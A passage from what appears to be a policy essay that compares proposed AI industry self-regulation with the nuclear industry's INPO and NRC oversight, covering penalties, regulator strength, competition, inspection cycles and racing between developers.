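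**Penalties** at INPO also depended on the insurer and the NRC. INPO could embarrass an executive or suspend a member, but the insurer could make a bad plant more expensive to run, and the NRC could close it. No insurer has similar power over frontier developers, which can train a model without insurance. Large customers or investors could supply some of the pressure, for instance by requiring a satisfactory report from an outside evaluator before signing a contract. Expulsion from the proposed AI standards body would hurt a company only if customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with companies outside it.

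Rees described the NRC, the regulator behind INPO, as a "gorilla in the closet". Having a regulator is not enough, since chemical plants had one too. INPO must make sure that the NRC hears about any breach of federal rules that a utility fails to report, whereas the chemical association received only its members' assessments of themselves. The National Commission adds a warning from finance. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission began letting a handful of global investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The banks were well informed and had a great deal to lose, but the commission's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

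AI developers face a much weaker regulator than nuclear plant operators do. California can fine developers for breaking a safety framework, while the nuclear regulator can close a plant. The proposed bill to require embedded evaluators would bring AI closer to the nuclear arrangement.

The nuclear industry may soon provide a better test of how much the regulator matters. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a senior official said that the agency was considering "pretty ambitious updates to the oversight process" because plants had performed so well for so long. If the NRC inspects less and plants stay safe, INPO's own methods contribute more to safety than Rees's account implies. Until then, three cases can't show which of the four conditions was responsible for INPO's success, because INPO had them all.

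### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear utilities seldom competed for the same customers. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices set by the state, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose business to one that spent less. Rees listed weak competition among the reasons for INPO's success. Some states later opened their electricity markets, and INPO reports that the industry continued to support INPO's mission and methods throughout. That is mildly encouraging, but competing power companies still sell an identical product, and well-run plants are usually profitable.

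In nuclear power, the lone racer's payoff from the first section's table was low. A utility that skimped on maintenance saved some money, but it took no customers from its neighbours and risked an expensive shutdown. Chemical and DNA companies do compete for customers, so they are more like AI developers in this respect. Their programmes required much less than the nuclear industry's, and competition still strained the DNA companies.

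INPO's two-year inspection cycle suits reactors that run for decades, but a frontier AI developer releases several generations of models in that time. At Peach Bottom, 27 months passed between the inspectors' first warning and the shutdown. If an AI developer took that long to respond to an evaluator's warning, it would already have replaced the models the warning was about.

The firms in these industries were not racing for a decisive lead. Peach Bottom's two reactors were still shut in January 1988, ten months after the NRC's order. Their owner lost sales, but it could expect to sell as much electricity as before once they restarted, and no other utility could make the plant obsolete in the meantime. The leading AI developers are only a few months apart, so one that stopped for ten months could expect to come back behind all the others.
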